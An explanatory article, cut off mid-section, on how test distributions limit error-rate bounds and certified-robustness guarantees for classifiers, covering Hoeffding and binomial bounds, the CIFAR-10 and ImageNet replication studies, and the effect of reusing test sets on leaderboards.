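# Why machine-learning guarantees depend on the test distribution, and what this means for certified robustness

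## What a guarantee about a classifier says

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for a scanned image, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour engineers fit to a large collection of examples instead of writing by hand. Nobody can find a network's mistakes by reading its numerical weights, so people need other evidence to trust it. An error rate measures how often the classifier is wrong, and a robustness guarantee concerns whether any small change to an input can change its label. Most published figures of either kind are averages over some population of inputs, so they can change a lot when the population changes, even if the classifier stays the same.

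### Error rates and the distribution behind them

A labelled example is a pair (x, y): an input x together with its correct label y. Statisticians treat such pairs as random draws from a probability distribution D, which fixes how likely each pair is to turn up. The error rate of a classifier f on D is then

P[ f(x) ≠ y ], for (x, y) drawn from D,

the probability that f mislabels a fresh draw. Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody knows D. Developers instead keep a test set, a finite list of labelled examples that played no part in training, and count the mistakes on it.

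The count is a fair estimate only if the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and none depends on another. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, warned that i.i.d. data may still not resemble the inputs a model receives in use. Benchmark photographs tend to be tidy, typical views of their subject. A state-of-the-art vision model of the time gave only the tag "material" to Goodfellow's own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag.

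It therefore helps to distinguish between the test distribution, which the test set is drawn from, and the deployment distribution, which the inputs in use are drawn from. The test distribution is often narrower than people assume. MNIST, for example, is a widely used collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Mu and Lim (2025) suggest in *Get Global Guarantees* that anyone who wants to treat it as an unbiased sample should define the population as American employees and high-school students, although people take it to represent handwriting in general.

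### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

A classifier with a very low error rate can still mislabel inputs that somebody has altered on purpose. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an evasion attack as one in which an attacker modifies an input at deployment time to produce an adversarial example, which resembles the original but which the model labels differently. For images, the change can be too small for a human to notice. NIST traces early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004, before two groups independently found efficient attacks on neural networks in 2013.

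To state a provable property, researchers fix a perturbation set, meaning the changed versions of x that the attacker may use. Usually it is a ball: all points within some distance ε of x. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier ε-robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within that distance. A certificate is a proof of this property for one input, and the distance it covers is the certified radius. The property concerns stability and nothing else. If the model is wrong at x, Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate shows only that it stays wrong all around x. Correctness enters with robust accuracy,

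P[ f(x) = y and f is ε-robust at x ], for (x, y) drawn from D,

and D enters along with it.

The literature does not fully agree on what counts as a successful attack. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares several similar definitions. An attack can be said to succeed when the classifier is wrong about the altered input x′, when its answer on x′ differs from the true label of the original x, or whenever its answer changes. These definitions agree if the classifier labels x correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. They differ when the radius is large enough to turn a 4 into a 9. A classifier that labels the new image "9" is right about x′, but the attack still counts as successful if that answer is compared with the label of x.

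### A classifier with two groups of inputs

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups, with A making up 98% of the test distribution and B the other 2%. The classifier mislabels 1% of A and 40% of B, so its error rate on the test distribution is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% = 1.78%. Suppose also that the classifier is both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 70% of A and 30% of B. By the same weighting, this holds on 69.2% of the whole test distribution.

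| Mix of inputs | Error rate | Correct and certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% A, 2% B (test distribution) | 1.78% | 69.2% |
| Half A, half B | 20.5% | 50% |
| B alone | 40% | 30% |

Only the mix of A and B changes between the rows of this table. The classifier stays the same, and every individual certificate remains true. A tester could easily miss the problem, because a test set of 1,000 examples would contain only about 20 from B. The classifier would get about 8 of those wrong, along with roughly 10 of the examples from A. A total of about 18 errors looks excellent, so the tester would have to sort the errors by group to see the problem.

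### "For all" and "on average"

A guarantee about a classifier can cover inputs, perturbations of each input, and random draws of the data used for training, tuning or testing. For each of these, it may hold in all cases, or only on average or with high probability. Most confusion about robustness claims comes from mistaking a guarantee that holds on average for one that holds in all cases, or from assuming that a guarantee covering all cases of one kind, such as perturbations, also covers all cases of another, such as inputs.

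An objective that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed for training robust networks has one of each:

The expected worst-case loss is E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the average E is over (x, y) from D and the maximum is over δ in S.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the allowed perturbations, and L for the loss, a penalty for bad predictions. The maximum means that the attacker can choose any perturbation in S, but not the input x, because E averages over inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expression equals one minus the robust accuracy. A low value means that the worst perturbation of a typical input does little harm, but some inputs, or a group such as B, can still have high loss under attack.

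The strongest form of guarantee over inputs is pointwise, meaning that it holds for the particular x at hand. A conditional guarantee holds for each input value or within each named group, while a marginal guarantee holds only on average. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, measured how much computation the pointwise form takes. Their baseline was randomized smoothing, which certifies an input by running the network on many noisy copies of it. On ImageNet photographs, at radius 0.14, smoothing certified 70.06% of images and took 1,950 runs per image for the certificate alone. Their substitute took one run and certified 56.11%, but with a marginal guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though a perturbation has flipped their prediction. They state that this bound does not apply to any particular input,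 class or subpopulation. In the two-group example, group B is 2% of inputs, so every member of B could be a false approval and the average could still be below 5%.

The usual contrast is between perturbations chosen by an attacker and random noise. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a score for each. Adversarial robustness at an input is 1 if the label stays correct under every allowed perturbation, and 0 otherwise. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the label stays correct under a random allowed perturbation. If a random perturbation has a one in a thousand chance of making the label wrong, the adversarial score is 0 and the probabilistic score is 0.999. The adversarial score is never higher than the probabilistic score, because whenever the adversarial score is 1, the probabilistic score is also 1. The same is true of their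 averages over D.

The gentler score depends on the distribution of the noise. Wang and colleagues observe that people rarely know this distribution, and that the Gaussian or uniform noise common in the literature is only illustrative. They therefore take the lowest score over a set of noise distributions. If the set includes noise that always lands on one chosen point, the result drops to the adversarial score.

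The random draw of data is easier to overlook because it happens before anyone publishes a number. The 5% bound above is partly an average over calibration sets, the held-out examples used to set the method's threshold, so the true rate for a user's own calibration set can be higher. Training is also random. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. Accuracy averaged 99.47% with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, a spread that was small partly because training stopped once accuracy reached 99.4%. The share of 100 test images with a proof of robustness at radius 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. All ten networks were tested on the same images, so chance in the choice of test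 images does not explain this variation. Ten seeds of one small architecture are weak evidence about networks in general, but they show that a certified score for one trained network may not hold for another trained the same way.

A bound in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) covers inputs, perturbations and the data draw at once. Suppose s out of m calibration examples hold a certificate, each of which allows a failure probability φ under random perturbation. Then, with probability at least 1 − ψ over the draw of the calibration set, a fresh example under a fresh random perturbation meets the robustness criterion with probability at least

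(1 − φ) × max{ 0, s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / 2m ) }.

With 700 certificates among 1,000 examples, φ = 1% and ψ = 5%, this comes to about 65%. The square-root term allows for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance. The 65% is averaged over inputs and noise, so it is no longer guaranteed if either distribution changes or if someone chooses the perturbation.

Such bounds are hard to express in words. In one kind of guarantee from the literature that Mu and Lim spell out, the claim that the probability of misclassification stays small is nested inside two other probabilities. The nesting is legitimate because the innermost probability is over perturbations, the next is over the sample used to estimate it, and the outermost is over inputs. A summary that keeps only one of the three changes the claim.

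### Testing and verification

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) distinguishes two ways to check whether a guarantee holds. Testing means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, while verification means giving strong reasons to believe that it will behave correctly across a wide range of conditions, including ones nobody has tried. Either can be limited to naturally occurring inputs or include arbitrary ones, such as those an attacker crafts. Measuring error on a test set is testing on natural inputs. Statistical learning theory provides verification for natural inputs by bounding the error rate on further draws from the same distribution. Running an attack against the classifier is testing on crafted inputs, and a robustness certificate is verification that covers crafted inputs, at least in the neighbourhood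 of one point.

Testing gives a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure, but a security engineer needs an upper bound. An attack that finds no failures may simply be weak, and NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. For robust accuracy, attacks give an upper bound and certificates give a lower bound. Mu and Lim call the exact value intractable, given that a single MNIST image can have over 10²⁰⁰ neighbours.

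In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot described verification as in its infancy. The tools have since improved enough to support a yearly competition, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier Le and Cao used, won it from 2021 to 2025. But faster tools don't remove the two limits that Goodfellow and Papernot identified in verifying neighbourhoods around chosen points.

The neighbourhoods are somewhat arbitrary. Researchers use small balls because human observers agree that everything in a small enough ball deserves the same label. The full region that deserves the label is presumably larger and has no simple shape. Goodfellow gives an example from MNIST in which a certain 4 and a certain 9 are 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, while a 4 and a noisy copy of it are 4.8 apart. A ball wide enough to include the harmless noise is therefore wide enough to reach a different digit. Using a single radius for all inputs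 is also awkward. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, note that a point deep inside its class should tolerate large changes, while near a boundary even a tiny radius may be acceptable.

The other limit is that nobody can list all the inputs near which the classifier should be constant, because nobody can foresee every input it will receive. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) stresses that proofs for the neighbourhoods already checked do not carry over to the rest. Robustness cannot be required at every point either, because any classifier that uses more than one label has points arbitrarily close to a boundary between labels. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) explains that local robustness must fail at these points unless the classifier may abstain. A property that covers all possible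 inputs also has to cover meaningless noise, which few users care about.

To partly address the limits of local checks, Katz and colleagues suggested picking the points at random from a distribution thought to represent the input space. Each certificate is valid whatever the distribution, but conclusions about unchecked points depend on whether the distribution does represent the input space.

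## How a test set bounds the error rate

A test set may hold a few thousand examples, while a classifier in use can receive millions of unchecked inputs. If a tester draws fresh examples independently from a distribution D and counts a finished classifier's mistakes, elementary probability turns that count into an upper limit on the error rate over all of D, with a known chance that the limit is wrong. This works for any classifier, however complicated.

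### From a count of errors to an upper bound

Let f be a classifier with unknown error rate p on D. Let Xᵢ be 1 if f mislabels the i-th of n test examples and 0 otherwise. Each Xᵢ equals 1 with probability p, because the example comes from D and had no influence on f. The Xᵢ are independent because the examples are. The number of errors, K = X₁ + … + Xₙ, therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in n independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

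The remaining task is to show that K/n rarely falls far below p. Hoeffding's inequality does this. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form for independent variables with limited ranges. For variables that are always 0 or 1, it becomes

P[ p − K/n ≥ ε ] ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The tester picks δ, the acceptable chance of a wrong bound, sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set,

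p ≤ K/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 200 errors in 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the square root is 1.22 percentage points, so the error rate is at most 3.22%.

Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for error rates near one half, where counts vary most. At low error rates the count varies much less, and a tester can exploit this by using the binomial distribution directly. For any candidate value of p, the probability of seeing K errors or fewer is

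P[ K or fewer errors ] = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to K.

The probability of seeing this few errors or fewer falls as the true error rate p rises. The upper bound is the largest p for which that probability is at least δ. This bound is one side of the interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For 200 errors in 10,000 test examples, it is 2.25%.

| Method (200 errors in 10,000) | Upper bound at 95% | Two-sided 95% interval |
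|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.22% | 0.64% to 3.36% |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 2.25% | 1.73% to 2.29% |

The exact bound can hardly be improved. Langford (2005) points out in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* that it fails exactly a fraction δ of the time for any classifier whose error rate is large enough. Langford recommends it over the common shortcut of taking the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. If a test finds no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, even though a finite test can't prove that a classifier is perfect.

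The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers each drew their own test set from D and computed the bound, at least 95% of their bounds would be no lower than p.

The same derivation covers any outcome scored as yes or no, including "correct and certified at radius 0.5". If 6,920 of 10,000 test examples pass, Hoeffding's inequality shows that at least 68.0% of D would pass, at 95% confidence. With only 100 test examples, the allowance for sampling error grows from 1.2 percentage points to 12.

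### When the test finds no errors

With K = 0 the binomial sum has a single term, (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Setting e^(−pn) equal to δ gives

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

If a model makes no errors on n test examples, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is (ln 20)/n, or about 3/n. For 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.22%, about forty times as much.

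The rule also shows how much testing a strong claim needs. To show at 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million examples with no errors. At 99% confidence the number is 4.6 million. A single error raises the 95% requirement to about 4.7 million. The examples also need correct labels. If one label in a thousand were wrong, a perfect classifier would appear to make about 3,000 errors in three million examples.

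### What the argument assumes

The step from a count of past errors to a rate of future errors has three premises:

- **Fixed classifier:** the test examples had no influence on the classifier.
- **Independence:** the test examples do not depend on one another.
- **Same distribution:** the inputs and labels in deployment come from the D that supplied the test set.

The bound can fail if the classifier depends on the test examples. A program could store all 10,000 test examples with their labels and guess at random among ten labels on any other input. It would make no errors on the test, so the zero-failure rule would give a bound of 0.03%, yet its error rate on fresh inputs would be about 90%. The rule assumes that each Xᵢ equals 1 with probability p, but for this program every Xᵢ is certain to be 0. Developers who choose among many models by their test scores create a weaker form of this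 dependence, which the next section examines.

Dependence can also arise without anyone looking at the test set. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues found in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that about 800 of the test images were near-duplicates of training images, and most classifiers labelled 99% to 100% of these correctly. The effect on the overall score was small. They calculated that a model with 93% accuracy on the full test set would have about 92.4% accuracy without the near-duplicates.

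Without independence, each Xᵢ still equals 1 with probability p, and K/n is still right on average. But the errors no longer behave like independent coin tosses, so their count can stray much further from its average than the formulas allow. Suppose the 10,000 test images are really 100 video clips of 100 frames each, and the classifier gets either every frame of a clip right or every frame wrong. Then 200 errors means two misclassified clips out of 100. The exact bound for 2 errors in 100 is 6.2%, compared with 2.25% for 200 in 10,000. Langford gives the example of rain forecasting, where one day's weather resembles the next day's, and considers independence a reasonable approximation only for well-separated days.

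If the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the test set, the bound on p still holds, but p is no longer the chance of an error on the next input. Recht and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images from the same image source, carefully copying the original selection procedure. One of the models they tested made errors on 2.0% of the original test images, the rate in the worked example, with an exact 95% interval of 1.7% to 2.3%. Its error rate on the new images was 6.3%, far above that interval. Recht and colleagues attribute such increases mainly to the new images being slightly harder, which would mean that even a careful copy of the procedure produced a different distribution.

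A larger test set would have narrowed the interval around the error rate on D, but it would not have bounded the error rate on another distribution Q. If f gets any inputs wrong, Q could consist entirely of those inputs.

### What "distribution-free" means

Statisticians describe the Hoeffding and binomial bounds as distribution-free. Write err_D(f) for the error rate of f on D, and U(S) for the upper bound computed from a test set S. The guarantee is then:

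A test set S of n independent draws from a distribution D gives an upper bound U(S) on a classifier's error rate on D. For every D and every fixed classifier f, this bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S: P[ err_D(f) ≤ U(S) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee holds for every distribution D, so the tester need not know D or assume anything about its shape. This is possible because the count of errors depends on D only through p. But the guarantee bounds the error rate only on D, the distribution that supplied the test set S. It would be false if the error rate were measured on an arbitrary distribution Q.

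*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error rate of classifiers that label an image by a majority vote among the most similar reference images, with similarity measured in a trained network's internal representation. The best bound was 23.1% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. For the same network, the bound was 43.0% on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that Recht and colleagues built to imitate ImageNet's. The paper describes this as extending the certificate to distribution shift, but the reference images and the evaluation images both came from ImageNet-V2, with labels. Each bound therefore applies to the distribution that supplied its evaluation images, and the 23.1% bound does not apply to ImageNet-V2, where the measured error was 37.5%.

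The gap between measured error and bound was also wider on ImageNet-V2 (5.5 points) than on ImageNet (2.2 points). Sample size explains this better than the harder setting, which is the explanation Göring and colleagues give. They held out a fifth of each dataset for evaluation, or 2,000 images from ImageNet-V2 and 10,000 from ImageNet, and their formula gives roughly these two gaps for those sample sizes.

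Conformal prediction is distribution-free in the same sense. It outputs a set of labels with a stated chance of containing the correct one. A later section covers it and the no-free-lunch theorem, which limits what any learning method can achieve across all distributions.

### Bounds computed from training data

Labelled examples reserved for a test set cannot be used to improve the classifier. A test set also measures only a finished classifier, so it cannot be used to predict whether learning will succeed. Learning theory addresses both problems with bounds computed from the training data. However, training chooses the classifier to fit that data, which violates the test-set bound's assumption that the classifier was fixed before the data were seen.

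The basic method is to prove a bound for every classifier that training could have produced. Suppose there are M of them. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/M, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. This step is the union bound. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all M classifiers at once,

error rate on D ≤ training error + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

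The formula covers all the candidates, so it remains valid for the one that training selects. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 candidates, the allowance is 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 for a single fixed classifier. Langford describes a refinement that gives larger shares of δ to classifiers with shorter descriptions. These classifiers then get tighter bounds, provided that the shares are fixed before anyone sees the data.

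A neural network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power 32,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the allowance comes to about 1,360 percentage points. The resulting bound is true but vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Getting the allowance below 100 points would take more than 11 million examples.

If the weights can take any real value, M is infinite and counting classifiers no longer works. VC theory, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, instead counts the different ways the classifiers can label a finite sample. The VC dimension of a class of two-label classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in the plane can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension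 is 3. A finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, which means that with enough data the training errors of all classifiers in the class are close to their true error rates at the same time.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, requires a guarantee about the learning algorithm. For every distribution D and every target rule in the class, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a classifier with error at most ε. The number of examples and the computing time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. A test set cannot provide such a guarantee in advance. Langford notes that the PAC guarantee requires extra assumptions, such as that the correct rule belongs to a known class.

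The number of examples these guarantees require grows in proportion to the VC dimension. For networks whose units are on/off switches, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives a VC dimension of order at most W log W, where W is the number of weights. As *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) explains, modern networks often have orders of magnitude more weights than training examples, which makes classical bounds vacuous. Such networks can fit even random labels perfectly.

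A uniform bound is looser when it must hold for every distribution D. Suppose labels are drawn at random from ten classes and a network fits the training set perfectly. Its training error is 0%, but its true error rate is 90%. A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the sample size must allow for this 90-point gap, even when the labels are real and the network learns well. Goodfellow and Papernot observed in 2017 that guarantees from learning theory were often too conservative for engineers to use.

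Newer methods avoid bounding the error of every network in the class. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of a simpler substitute model, then adds an allowance for how often that model and the real network disagree on unlabelled data. For one network on CIFAR-10, the resulting bound was 17.4%, while the measured test error was 5.8%. Göring and colleagues obtained a bound of 12.4% for a larger network with a measured error of 4.3%.

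In one study, researchers divided the training data into five parts and trained five networks, each without one part. On the part left out, they measured how often a nearest-neighbour vote was wrong (5.7%) and how often it disagreed with the network trained without that part (1.8%). They then used unlabelled test images to measure how often that network disagreed with the full network, which was trained on all five parts (1.2%). The full network can be wrong only if at least one of these three things happens, so its error rate is at most the sum of their true rates. Adding allowances for sampling chance to the measured rates gives an upper bound of 12.4%.

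This is a large advance on vacuous bounds, but an ordinary test set still gives a far tighter one. The same network misclassified 4.3% of the 10,000 labelled test images, and from this the exact binomial method gives an upper bound below 4.7% on its error rate. In 2005, Langford likewise found that the best training-set bounds for a simpler kind of classifier were informative but looser than test-set bounds.

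All these bounds still rely on the same-distribution premise. Bazinet and colleagues, for example, assume that the training data and the unlabelled data are independent draws from the D on which they bound the error. Real datasets may violate this premise even before deployment. Recht and colleagues note that ImageNet's training images came from several search engines, while its validation images came almost entirely from the photo site Flickr. A bound computed from those training images would not necessarily apply to the validation images.

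### What the bound implies for group B

A bound can satisfy all three premises and still reveal nothing about part of D. In the two-group example, the classifier mislabels 40% of group B but only 1.78% of the whole test distribution, because B makes up just 2% of it. A test on 10,000 examples would find about 178 errors, which gives an exact upper bound of 2.01% at 95% confidence. The overall error rate is at least B's share multiplied by B's error rate, so the most that a user can conclude about B is

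error rate on B ≤ 2.01% / 2% = 100.5%.

This bound is vacuous. Even with an unlimited test set, which would give the overall error rate of 1.78% exactly, we could conclude only that B's error rate is at most 89%.

A tester who records the group of each example can do much better. About 200 of the 10,000 examples come from B, and they are independent draws from B's distribution, so the same method applies with n = 200. With 80 errors, it shows that the error rate on B is at most 46%. To show that B's error rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 error-free examples from B, which would take about 15,000 draws from D. If the tester wanted this 1% bound for each of 50 groups, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold, the union bound would raise the requirement to about 690 error-free examples per group. This works only for groups that the tester can identify in the test set.

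## How the choice and reuse of a test set affects the result

The bounds in the previous section assume that the test set is drawn from some distribution D. People build test sets by picking a source of images, recruiting annotators and deciding which images to discard. These decisions determine D, and usually nobody can describe it exactly. Researchers then score many classifiers on the same examples and use the results to design new ones, which undermines the assumption that the test examples did not influence the classifier.

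### Deciding which images to keep

ImageNet's builders collected candidate photographs from the web and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to select the ones that showed a named object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Recht and colleagues gathered a new pool of candidates from Flickr and drew three test sets from it, using a different rule for each.

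| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-selected images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets by hand and removed any images with wrong labels. The choice of rule still changed average accuracy by about 14 percentage points. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst of the convolutional networks they tested that were more advanced than AlexNet, a network from 2012.

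Similarly, if annotators found the images in group B of the two-group example confusing, a rule that kept only images with high agreement could remove B altogether. The measured error rate would then be about 1% instead of 1.78%, with no change to the classifier.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Suppose a classifier has error rate L_S on the original test set S and L_S′ on a new one, S′. Let D and D′ be the distributions behind the two sets. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts:

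L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, comes from fitting classifiers to the particular examples in S. The distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, comes from building the new set differently, even by accident. The remaining term is the sampling gap (Recht and colleagues call it the generalization gap), which comes only from the random draw of S′. Only L_S and L_S′ can be measured, so the three gaps have to be inferred.

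Recht and colleagues tried to keep the distributions of their new test sets as close as possible to the originals. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. The researchers drew from the same collection and matched the mix of keywords within each class. This mattered because the mix can be unusual. The most common keyword for airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates under the original annotators' instructions, and another removed the doubtful ones. For ImageNet, the team used Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and copied the original task for workers. The ImageNet results below use the test set that matched the original selection frequencies.

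Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The new scores were nevertheless easy to predict from the old ones:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

On CIFAR-10, for example, the formula turns original accuracies of 90% and 95% into 79.4% and 87.9%, so a lead of 5 percentage points grows to 8.5. Rankings hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 classifier stayed first, and the best ImageNet classifier fell to third, almost tied with the new leader.

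Random sampling cannot explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most 2 points either way. Adaptivity also explains them poorly. Later classifiers came after more years of tuning on the same test images, so adaptivity should have made them lose more accuracy on new images, but they lost less. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drops to the distribution gap.

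A cross-validation experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that tuning did not inflate the original test score. Researchers retrained one network five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the training images and adding the original test images to the rest. The network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images, compared with 93.6% on the original test set and 84.9% on the new one. If tuning had inflated the original test score, it should have been noticeably higher than the held-out scores.

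Still, nobody could identify what had changed between the original and new CIFAR-10 test sets. A network trained to tell their images apart was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Nine graduate students labelled the images that classifiers found hardest, and did about as well on the new ones as on the originals. The distribution gap on CIFAR-10 was therefore inferred by ruling out other explanations. A network trained to resist adversarial perturbations fell almost exactly on the same line relating original to new accuracy as the other networks, so its training gave no extra protection against the change.

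The experiment also can't rule out that tuning on the test set raised every classifier's score on it by about the same number of points, since the rankings and slopes would then be the same. Ruling this out would require a second test set from the original collection effort, kept hidden for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of none for either benchmark.

### Why the ImageNet scores fell

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the ImageNet drop to the matching of selection frequencies, the procedure meant to prevent it. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is a noisy measurement, and ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter, while the new Flickr candidates had not. A Flickr image with a measured frequency of 75% is therefore likely to have a lower true frequency, while an ImageNet image with the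 same measurement is more likely to have a higher one. As a result, matching the measured frequencies pairs ImageNet images with harder Flickr images. In a simplified model of this process, with the paper's illustrative distributions, ten workers per image would leave 29% of the new test set distributed like the unfiltered pool.

They tested the explanation by showing each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurements had put the new set slightly higher. After they corrected for this difference, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5). The size of the correction depends on the statistical method, and two simpler methods left drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points.

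This supports the view that the new images were harder and explains why. But it also weakens one argument against adaptivity. The corrected slope for ImageNet is 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clear that better classifiers improve more on the new images than on the original ones. The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptivity, other differences between the two sets, or both.

Another explanation is that many photographs show several objects, but ImageNet's standard score accepts only one label per image. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) reports more than one valid label for about 48% of the images in ImageNet-V2 (the rebuilt set) and 16% of those in the original. Across 315 classifiers, accuracy by the standard score was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original. When any valid label counted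 as correct, the gap was 0 to 11 points, and for 78 classifiers it was below 1 point.

These figures probably overstate the role of the labels, because the extra labels for the two sets came from separate annotation projects. An earlier study that Anzaku and colleagues cite labelled 1,000 images from each set and found multiple valid labels for 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones, a much smaller difference. Anzaku and colleagues also report a gap of 0 to 6 points on a score that measures how well classifiers find all the valid labels. This is a different ability, so the smaller gap does not show how much of the original drop the labels explain.

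### Why reuse breaks the bound

Suppose a test set has 10,000 examples with two equally common labels, and a developer scores 1,000 programs that guess at random. Each program has a true error rate of 50%, but the luckiest will have a measured error of about 48.4%. Hoeffding's bound for a single classifier then puts that program's true error rate at no more than 49.6%, which is false. The union bound, which accounts for all 1,000 programs, gives a correct limit of 50.6%.

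The fix works because the developer chose all 1,000 programs without looking at any scores. A developer who uses the scores can distort the result far more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit lists of predicted labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits random lists, keeps those that score better than chance, and submits a majority vote of the lists kept. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages.

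With 1,000 random lists and 10,000 examples, the vote would have a measured error of about 43%, although it would still be guessing on new examples. A union bound over the 1,001 submissions would give an upper limit of about 45% on the true error, which is also false. The last submission depended on the earlier scores, so it could have been any of an enormous number of lists, and a valid union bound would have to cover them all.

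### Limiting what the scores reveal

A test set can stay reliable when reused if the scores reveal little about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple version of the argument. If everything the developer has learned from the test set fits into b bits, the developer could have learned at most 2ᵇ different things. Each leads to one next classifier, so a union bound over 2ᵇ classifiers covers whichever one the developer chooses next.

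Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm applies this idea to leaderboards. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if a submission beats the previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the published error rate can improve at most 20 times, so even a long series of submissions reveals little about the test set. In Blum and Hardt's simulations, the majority-vote attack badly distorted an ordinary leaderboard but had a small effect on a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin.

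The proved guarantee is much weaker than this performance suggests. For 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula gives an allowance of about 16 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. The guarantee also covers only the best score so far, and it assumes contestants cannot get extra information by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for contestants with several accounts, but the number of test examples it requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

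Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a developer's results on training data with the results on hidden test data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ, the algorithm returns the test result with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single example can affect an answer. The number of results Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that only a limited number fail the check.

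Both methods restore a bound on D, but neither reduces the distribution gap.

### How much overfitting has occurred

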